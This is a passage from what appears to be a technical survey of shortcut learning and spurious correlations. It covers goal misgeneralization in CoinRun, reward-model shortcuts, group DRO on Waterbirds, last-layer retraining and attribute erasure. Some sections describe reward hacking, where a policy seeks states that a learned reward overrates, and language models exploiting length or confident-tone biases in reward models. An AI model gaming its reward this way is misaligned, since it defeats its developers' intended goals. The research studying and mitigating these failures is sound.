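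Shah, Varma and colleagues say that a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, even if the model doesn't represent the goal internally or desire it. They even say the pneumonia classifier has the goal of detecting the hospital. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, the model must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. If an agent needed long retraining to recognize a coin, its failure would not count.

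CoinRun is a case of shortcut learning. Langosco and colleagues compare the agent to classifiers that use unreliable features, and they describe the training levels as underspecified. They still distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that merely fails, because they argue the first can do more damage. The CoinRun results establish that the agent learned a shortcut, but they are weaker evidence that it has anything as definite as a goal.

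### Showing a person two possible rewards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent that only moved or jumped to the right, choosing its actions at random, got 55.50%, because many coins are in the way. The researchers suggest that the standard agent gained the extra 3.63 points by avoiding monsters and holes. They also observed it jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

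Their alternative, ACE, keeps more than one hypothesis about the reward, as DivDis does with labels:

1. The agent explores 50 of the new levels for 50 steps each, without receiving any reward.
2. ACE compares these images with the training data and produces two possible reward functions. In this case, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
3. A person sees an image that scores highly under each function and picks the right one.
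4. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

ACE got the coin in 71.70% of levels, 16.20 percentage points more than the baseline. A version that skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two functions got it in 65.42%. These results suggest that the original training levels contained enough information to identify the coin as a possible source of reward. However, ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it produced the two functions. Unlike the standard agent, it also practised in the new levels. None of the agents trained there with the true reward, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses come from the wrong goal and how many from the difficulty of the levels.

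Another approach is to make rare levels count for more during training. An agent's *regret* on a level is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. Suppose the coin is out of the way in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs right gets an average reward of 9.9 out of 10, so changing its behavior can raise the average by at most 0.1, but its regret on those levels is 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximizing the average reward allows goal misgeneralization, whereas minimizing the largest expected regret does not. In grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust than training on random levels, though they did not always find the policy that minimizes the largest expected regret. The approach still needs a level generator that can put the coin out of the way.

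*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's training pipeline is enough to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar environments. It covers agents from more than 100 pipelines, each in over 250 such environments.

### When the reward itself is learned

In CoinRun the reward was correct. For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward, so developers ask people which of two attempts is better and train a network to predict their answers. If *R*(ξ) is the total reward that the network gives to attempt ξ, the usual model is

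$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_1)}}{e^{R(\xi_1)} + e^{R(\xi_2)}}$$

A reward model trained on choices between options is a kind of classifier, so it can learn shortcuts too. In an example from Shah, Varma and colleagues, Alice picks a nonstop night flight that costs 7 over a one-stop night flight that costs 4 and a one-stop day flight that costs 8. Her true reward is −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night. But a reward of +1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and +2 for flying at night explains the same choice, and an assistant that learned it would look for expensive night flights.

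More data does not necessarily help. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward functions for robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons, and the input contained all the information needed to infer the true reward. The learned functions predicted new comparisons about as accurately as those in training. Yet policies trained on them earned very little true reward, and the learned functions consistently rated these policies above policies trained on the true reward. The comparisons came from a fixed set of attempts, but a policy can exploit the shortcut in the reward function by seeking out situations where the learned reward is high and the true reward is not, which is known as reward hacking.

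In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six grid-world tasks to study this failure. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to its goal and stops, still water indicates success, so the network may learn to reward still water. A policy trained on that reward can stop anywhere. In the other three, the goal has a particular position or colour in 90% of the training environments but not in testing.

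In their remedy, IMPEC, a person ranks recordings from worst to best. The method chooses the recording whose rank is likely to reveal the most about the network's weights. Ranking is efficient because each comparison implies the results of others. If the person makes no errors, at most 129 comparisons are enough to rank 32 recordings, which orders all 496 pairs. The table gives the average true return over five seeds, with standard deviations, for the same number of comparisons.

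| Task | Standard method | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room, with water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Lava, with water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava, goal in a new position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Fetching a key of a new colour | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Going to a door in a new position | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

The standard method's results varied so much with the water because the agent learned the spurious goal with some seeds and not with others. IMPEC learned it less often, but the authors describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. IMPEC made little difference in the last two tasks, and errors in people's answers could disrupt the ranking.

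### Longer answers and higher rewards

Developers of language models train reward models on people's choices between two answers. Better answers are often longer, so length can become a spurious attribute. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.533 between answer length and reward in a standard reward model, even though the training data contained no explicit preference for length. The paper's method reduced the correlation to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared, without making the resulting language model worse at reasoning. Length still accounted for about 22% of the variation in reward, down from 28%. Some of this effect may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more complete.

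Corrections can also make a bias worse on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a correction based on a length probe, a small model that predicts an answer's length from the reward model's representation. For one reward model already trained against length bias, the correction increased the rank correlation between length and reward on an unfamiliar benchmark from 0.369 to 0.441. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts optimization pressure to other biases. For instance, a language model that can no longer earn reward with longer answers might use more lists or a more confident tone.

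Pairs of equally good answers offer a more direct way to separate length from quality. Suppose the reward is *w*_q times quality plus *w*_ℓ times length. If two answers have the same quality but differ in length by *d*, and people rate them as tied, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(w_\ell d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-w_\ell d)$$

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). This is smallest when *w*_ℓ is zero, so each such pair pushes the model to ignore length. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which proposes another way to debias reward models, cites work by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues on "tie training" against spurious correlations. Ties can only correct for attributes that vary between the tied answers. If both answers are equally confident, for example, the pair gives the model no reason to stop rewarding confidence.

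## Reweighting and retraining when the attribute is labelled

If developers know which attribute is spurious and have recorded its value for each training example, they can sort the examples into groups and give the rare groups more influence. Most research on this approach uses the Waterbirds benchmark, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019).

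### The Waterbirds benchmark

In these pasted-together images, seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background. It has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

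After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%.

Sagawa and colleagues also used two existing datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men. In MultiNLI (MNLI), a sentence-inference dataset, words such as "never" in the second sentence often accompany the label "contradiction".

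### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss of the group that currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters and *n*_g for the number of examples in group *g*. Switching abruptly from one group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives every group a weight *q*_g and changes the weights gradually. In simplified form, each step first updates the weights and then the network:

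$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q L_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

The table works through one update of the weights with made-up losses and a step size η_q of 1.

| Group | Share of training images | Loss | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
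| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The 56 waterbirds on land now have about half the weight in the next change to the network, compared with 1.2% in ordinary training. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise their weight to 76%.

This method has a problem with large networks, which can memorize the exceptions. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, minimizing the worst group's loss barely changes the network. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorization by either penalizing large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times as strongly as usual or stopping training after a single pass through the images. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

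| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Group DRO helped on CelebA only with one of these restrictions, but on Waterbirds it gained 17 points even without them. The same restrictions made ordinary training worse, because a network that can't fit every image lowers its average loss most by fitting the common groups at the expense of the rare ones.

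Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the number of training examples in the group. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

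The labels don't have to describe the attribute exactly. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

### Resampling

A simpler remedy is to draw examples from every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO after tuning all the methods on validation data.

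| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Resampling achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets. It failed on MultiNLI, apparently because the model concentrated on the rarest group and did worse on the others. Group DRO can shift weight away from a group once the model performs well on it, whereas resampling keeps the proportions fixed. If the loss is convex in the parameters, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as group DRO. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and Sagawa and colleagues constructed a small non-convex example in which no fixed weights work.

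Developers can also discard examples until all the groups are the same size. Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset of its four groups has at most 224 images. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), ordinary training on such a subset still reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%. A network could hardly learn to recognize birds from so few images, so much of that ability probably came from pretraining on ImageNet.

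### Predicting a number instead of a class

These methods need a finite set of groups, which a regression task doesn't have. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, study tasks such as estimating the outdoor temperature from a webcam picture. The spurious attribute is the camera, because each camera records its own range of temperatures. Dividing the temperatures into bins creates groups, but some combinations of camera and bin may have no pictures.

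Binning also discards the similarity between neighbouring values. Xu and colleagues trained a network to estimate the angle of a rotated digit when the background colour correlated with the angle. The error grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the range that usually accompanied the colour. In a matching classification task, the network classified either nearly all or almost none of the images in an unfamiliar combination of class and colour correctly.

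Their method therefore lets similar groups share their counts before it reweights the data. If *n*_{b,a} is the number of pictures from camera *a* in bin *b*, the smoothed count and the resulting weight are

$$\tilde{n}_{b,a} = \sum_{a'} K_{aa'}\, n_{b,a'}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_{b,a}^{\,\alpha}}$$

where *K* measures how similar two cameras are, judged by their temperature ranges or by the network's representations of their pictures, and α sets the strength of the reweighting. A second factor smooths over neighbouring temperatures in the same way. Suppose that one camera has 2 pictures in a bin and a similar camera has 50, and that *K* gives their counts weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The smoothed count is 21.2, so with α = 1 the two pictures each get a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5. If the similar camera had no pictures in that bin, the weight would be 0.83. The method saves its largest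 weights for combinations that the network can't learn about from similar data. Xu and colleagues report consistent gains on tasks that include estimating age from faces and the running time of computer programs.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues propose a cheaper method, deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data, without group labels.
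2. Freeze every layer except the last, which predicts the class from a weighted sum of the features in the representation.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size.

The new layer is a logistic regression, so fitting it takes little time. Kirichenko and colleagues built the balanced dataset from part of each benchmark's validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO scored similarly, at 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%, but needed a group label for every training example. Waterbirds suits last-layer retraining because its validation set was designed to have equal numbers of each background. A validation set split off at random would contain few exceptions to the correlation.

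The method can work only if the representation already contains the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks on several versions of Waterbirds and then replacing the background in the test images with plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
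| 95% matching backgrounds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching backgrounds | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds recognized birds well once the background was removed. Ordinary training therefore often produces a network that can recognize the core feature but gives it too little weight in the last layer. The experiment shows less clearly whether the network learned the feature from Waterbirds or already had it from ImageNet.

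Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks without pretraining. They used images that joined an easy digit to a harder picture, like those on which Shah and colleagues had found that networks relied entirely on the digit. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a network with a new last layer could classify the harder pictures almost as well as one trained on those pictures alone. When the digit always matched the label, this still worked for pictures of clothing but not for pictures of cars and trucks.

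Retraining only the last layer can fail when the earlier layers have not learned useful features. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a network from scratch on photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts, such as a coloured border, that each matched the label 95% of the time. The network had not learned to represent the animals well, so retraining its last layer on images with randomized shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network.

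Changing a network's preference for texture also takes more than a new last layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on ImageNet pictures repainted in artistic styles, the share of choices based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, still far below the 81% reached by training the whole network on those pictures. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

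### Guessing the groups from a model's errors

If nobody has labelled the attribute in the training data, a model's mistakes can help find the exceptions. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and collect the training examples it misclassifies. They then train a second model on data that repeats each of these examples several times. The first model's training has to stop early because a fully trained network would memorize the exceptions and leave no errors to collect.

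Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a collection of toxic comments, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points, closing 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

Learning from Failure, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, trains two models at once. The first uses the loss (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss multiplies the usual gradient by *p*^*q*. With *q* = 0.7, an image on which the model is 90% confident of the right answer counts almost five times as much as one on which it is 10% confident, so the model concentrates on examples that fit the shortcut. The second model, which is the one the developer keeps, gives each example a weight of

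$$W = \frac{\log p_1}{\log p_1 + \log p_2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label. For a landbird on land with *p*₁ = 0.95 and *p*₂ = 0.7, the weight is 0.13. For a waterbird on land with *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.4, it is 0.77.

Neither method uses group labels to fit the final model, but a developer still has to choose the settings. In Just Train Twice, these include when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and found such labels essential both for their own method and for related ones. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods in this literature tune their settings this way. They argue that a developer who has these labels should also use them to fit the model, as last-layer retraining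 does.

### Editing the images

A developer who can change the spurious attribute without altering the core feature can break the correlation directly. This is easy in Waterbirds because the birds are cut-outs, so the same bird can be pasted onto a land or water background. Robotics researchers have generated new camera views of their demonstrations to break such correlations.

Alavi's method, PEEL, tries a list of candidate edits, measures how much each one changes the model's output, and retrains the model on images with the influential edits. An automated version also generates the list. It captions images that were difficult for the classifier and images that it classified confidently, and a language model uses the differences between the captions to form hypotheses. This version correctly identified background on Waterbirds and gender on CelebA as the spurious attributes.

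Making the edits was harder than finding out which ones to make. On Waterbirds, PEEL reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.0% with exact edits and 80.0% with edits from an image generator, compared with 74.1% for ordinary training. The generator rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background to the other type.

Edits that change the core feature but keep the old label are more harmful. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut and trained a model on images with edited backgrounds. When 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one of the other class, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. For a simplified linear model with two equally common classes, Alavi derived the share of such faulty edits at which some group starts to fail:

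$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}, \qquad R = \sum_{j} \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$$

Here *p* is the predictivity of the core feature, *ρ*_j is the predictivity of each shortcut that the edits don't cover, and σ(*R*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*R*)). If the core feature is right 95% of the time and one uncovered shortcut is right 90% of the time, the limit is 5.6%. If the edits cover that shortcut too, *R* is 0 and the limit rises to 50%.

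The formula's predictions were too optimistic for the watermarked birds, where only 21% of the images belonged to the smaller class. A correction for unequal classes gave limits of 3% and 21%, which matched the points where accuracy broke down. Alavi derived the correction after seeing the first predictions fail, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

### Several shortcuts at once

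Real data usually contain more than one shortcut, and suppressing one can increase a model's reliance on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues documented this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). One of their datasets, UrbanCars, has two spurious attributes, the background and an object next to the car.

In Alavi's linear model, a remedy can harm some groups even if the weight on the other shortcut stays the same. A feature with predictivity *p* adds log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the score for the correct class, or subtracts that amount if it is misleading. If the bird's appearance is right 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%, their contributions are 2.20, 2.94 and 2.20. The table gives the total score for images in which the bird's appearance indicates the right class. The model's answer is right if the score is positive.

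| Image | Score with both shortcuts | Score after removing the watermark's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts match the bird | 7.34 | 5.14 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 2.94 | 5.14 |
| Only the background misleads | 1.45 | −0.75 |
| Both mislead | −2.94 | −0.75 |

The watermark had offset the misleading background in the third row, so removing the watermark's influence makes a correct answer wrong, but the lowest score still improves. Alavi proved that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy.

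In networks trained on the watermarked birds, suppressing the watermark likewise lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading, from 91.9% to 86.2%, though worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8%. Suppressing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. On UrbanCars, Just Train Twice eliminated the drop in accuracy caused by unusual backgrounds but increased the drop caused by unusual objects to 16.4 points.

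Stojnić and colleagues found that training an encoder to ignore JPEG compression also made it less sensitive to other camera and compression traces, which they say contradicts the earlier work on multiple shortcuts. A likely explanation is that the traces all depend on fine pixel patterns, so one remedy can suppress them together, whereas a background and a watermark have little in common. In another of Alavi's experiments, with eight unrelated shortcuts, suppressing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

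### Newer comparisons

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that researchers rarely compare their methods with relevant alternatives, partly because the methods assume access to different information. Even for the baseline, ordinary training, reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 60% to 75% across papers. Alavi ran many of the methods with the same pretrained network and optimizer. The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method that needs no group labels.

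| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | not available |

Exact edits did best where they were possible, but the developer must be able to separate the image into its parts. Among the methods that use group labels, last-layer retraining did best on all three datasets, though Group DRO beat it by 80.1% to 71.9% on one version of the Spawrious benchmark. Alavi always kept the model from the end of training, which may have disadvantaged methods that depend on stopping early, such as Just Train Twice, which reached 81.1% on CelebA in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues.

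The ranking changes when exceptions are very scarce. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) gave each method 800 training images, with 8 in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each rare group. They used one dataset, of ovarian follicle images, in its original proportions instead. They also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which edits images to change the model's answer. A teacher then labels the edited images, and CFKD adds those whose true class has not changed to the training data.

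The table gives worst-group accuracy with correct group labels. For the first four datasets, it shows the version with one rare group.

| Dataset and spurious attribute | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair, gender | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
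| Breast cancer tissue, hospital | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the study's nine settings. However, Bender had helped develop CFKD, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. The other methods had no comparable source of information.

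Last-layer retraining also had to reuse the original training images. The network had usually memorized them, so they produced almost no loss and the new training barely changed the last layer. Last-layer retraining did much better on the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images and the network had not memorized them all. Group DRO started from the biased network, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

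Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the group labels automatically by clustering heatmaps, the technique that had exposed the horse tag. This worked well for the brightness of the squares but did not produce usable labels for gender. In one rare group of smiling faces, only 20% of the labels were correct. Choosing settings was not easy even with correct labels. When a rare group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a single image can determine which model the developer keeps.

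In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) combined rebalancing with changes to the representation and tested the combinations on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. The best models were trained on data that repeated examples from rare groups, and they also learned to represent the disease or digit separately from the spurious attribute. They were more robust than models trained with rebalancing alone and used a similar amount of computation.

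## Removing a named attribute from the representation

Reweighting changes how much each example counts, but the network can still represent the spurious attribute. A developer who has recorded the attribute for each training example can also try to remove it from the representation, so that the network can't use it.

### Training against an adversary

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a method with three parts. An encoder *E* turns the input *x* into a representation, a predictor *F* outputs the label *y* from that representation, and an adversary *D* tries to recover the attribute *a* from it. Training looks for a solution to

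$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(E(x)),\,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(D(E(x)),\,a)\big]$$

The adversary maximizes this expression by lowering its own loss. The encoder minimizes it by lowering the predictor's loss and raising the adversary's, and λ sets the balance between the two. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets ordinary training software make these updates in one pass. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. Task scrubbing, which made robot policies depend more on their instructions, uses the same kind of objective.

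An adversary trained with cross-entropy can at best reach a loss of H(*A*|*Z*), the uncertainty about the attribute *A* that remains once the representation *Z* is known. The attribute's entropy H(*A*) depends only on the data, so an encoder that raises this minimum loss lowers the mutual information I(*A*;*Z*) by the same amount.

In Ganin and colleagues' own work, the attribute is the domain, meaning whether an example comes from the labelled source data or from the unlabelled target data the model will have to work on. In a small demonstration, the source data were 300 points in two interlocking crescents, and the target data were similar points rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the adversarially trained one classified every point in both sets correctly.

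### The cost when attribute and label correlate

Removing the domain can make accurate prediction impossible if the labels have different frequencies in the two domains. In the pneumonia data described earlier, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images showed pneumonia. If the representation has the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier must report pneumonia in the same share *p* of images at both. A classifier that reports it too often or too rarely by some margin is wrong on at least that share of the images, so the two error rates satisfy

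$$\varepsilon_{\text{Sinai}} + \varepsilon_{\text{NIH}} \;\ge\; |0.342 - p| + |p - 0.012| \;\ge\; 0.33$$

A classifier that never reports pneumonia has a total of 0.354, so complete removal leaves almost no room to do better than that.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a version that also covers partial removal:

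$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d(Y_S, Y_T) - d(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2$$

Here *S* and *T* are the source and target domains, and *d* is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the representations. For the two hospitals, the distance between the label distributions is about 0.40, so if the representations are perfectly aligned, the total error is at least 0.08. This bound is weaker than the direct calculation, but it shows how the minimum error falls as the encoder keeps more of the difference between the hospitals.

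Equal label frequencies remove this obstacle but do not guarantee success. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5. An encoder that adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs aligns the domains perfectly, placing both between 0 and 1. But the label is now 1 above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target. Every rule is wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so its error rates in the two domains add up to 1.

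Zhao and colleagues also applied Ganin and colleagues' method to three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the target data rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source data kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. A developer who has labels for both domains can avoid the conflict by resampling the data so that the label frequencies match.

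### Removing only the excess

Resampling is harder in the copycat problem, where an imitation policy repeats the expert's previous action. The previous action is a nuisance feature, but it is usually also the right action. In the braking example, the driver brakes in 99% of the frames that follow a braking frame and in about 0.1% of the others. A policy with no information about the previous action would have to brake equally often after both kinds of frame. By the same calculation as for the hospitals, it would make at least 989 errors in 10,000 frames, compared with 1,000 for a policy that never brakes.

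Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the right action *a*ₜ as an extra input. Without a further term that compresses the representation, their objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(e_t),\,a_t)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(D(e_t, a_t),\,a_{t-1})\big]$$

where *e*ₜ is the representation of the last few observations. Consider a representation that contains the right action and nothing else. An ordinary adversary could use it to guess the previous action in 99.8% of the frames, so the encoder would have to discard it. The target-conditioned adversary already knows the right action, so this representation gives it no help, and the encoder can keep it. In terms of information, the encoder now minimizes I(*e*ₜ; *a*ₜ₋₁ | *a*ₜ) instead of I(*e*ₜ; *a*ₜ₋₁).

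The table gives average rewards on Wen and colleagues' six simulated robots, with five training runs per method.

| Task | Cloning from two frames | Ordinary adversary, with compression | Conditioned adversary, with compression | Conditioned adversary alone | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 1,970 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 322 | 1,086 | 683 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 607 | 671 | 696 | 4,963 |
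| Reacher | −64 | −55 | −54 | −57 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 929 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,260 | 1,336 |

Conditioning made a large difference on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah and almost none on Reacher and Walker2d. The full method, which used only the recordings, beat cloning on every task and did about as well as DAgger with 100 expert queries. Performance on Humanoid remained far below the expert's.

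Measurements on Hopper support the explanation. The ordinary policy's representation made it much easier to recover the previous action from the current one. The representation trained against the conditioned adversary did not: the squared error was 0.0060 with the representation and 0.0050 without it, so nearly all the excess information was gone. The policy trained this way predicted the expert's next action about ten times less accurately than plain cloning did, yet it earned more than twice the reward. An ordinary adversary made the predictions even worse. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet when the policy sees images instead of joint positions, which limits the method's usefulness for self-driving cars.

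### Linear erasure

Linear erasure edits the representation of a trained network, whereas adversarial training has to change the encoder. Erasure guarantees only that no *linear* function of the edited representation can predict the attribute.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced an early method, iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what remains. One round is not enough because several directions can each carry part of the information, but repeating the process can also remove a lot of other information. In an attempt to erase a word's part of speech from the language model BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

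*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on group averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of projection and disturbed the rest of the space less. *LEACE* (2023) explained why averages are the right target by proving that linear predictors of the attribute can't beat a constant guess if and only if the representation has the same mean for every value of the attribute. Equal means are sufficient because they make a linear predictor's average output the same in every group. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing the outputs with that average can't increase the expected loss, so a constant does at least as well.

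LEACE, the method, achieves equal means with the smallest possible change to the data, measured by the average squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,\big(x - \mathbb{E}[x]\big)$$

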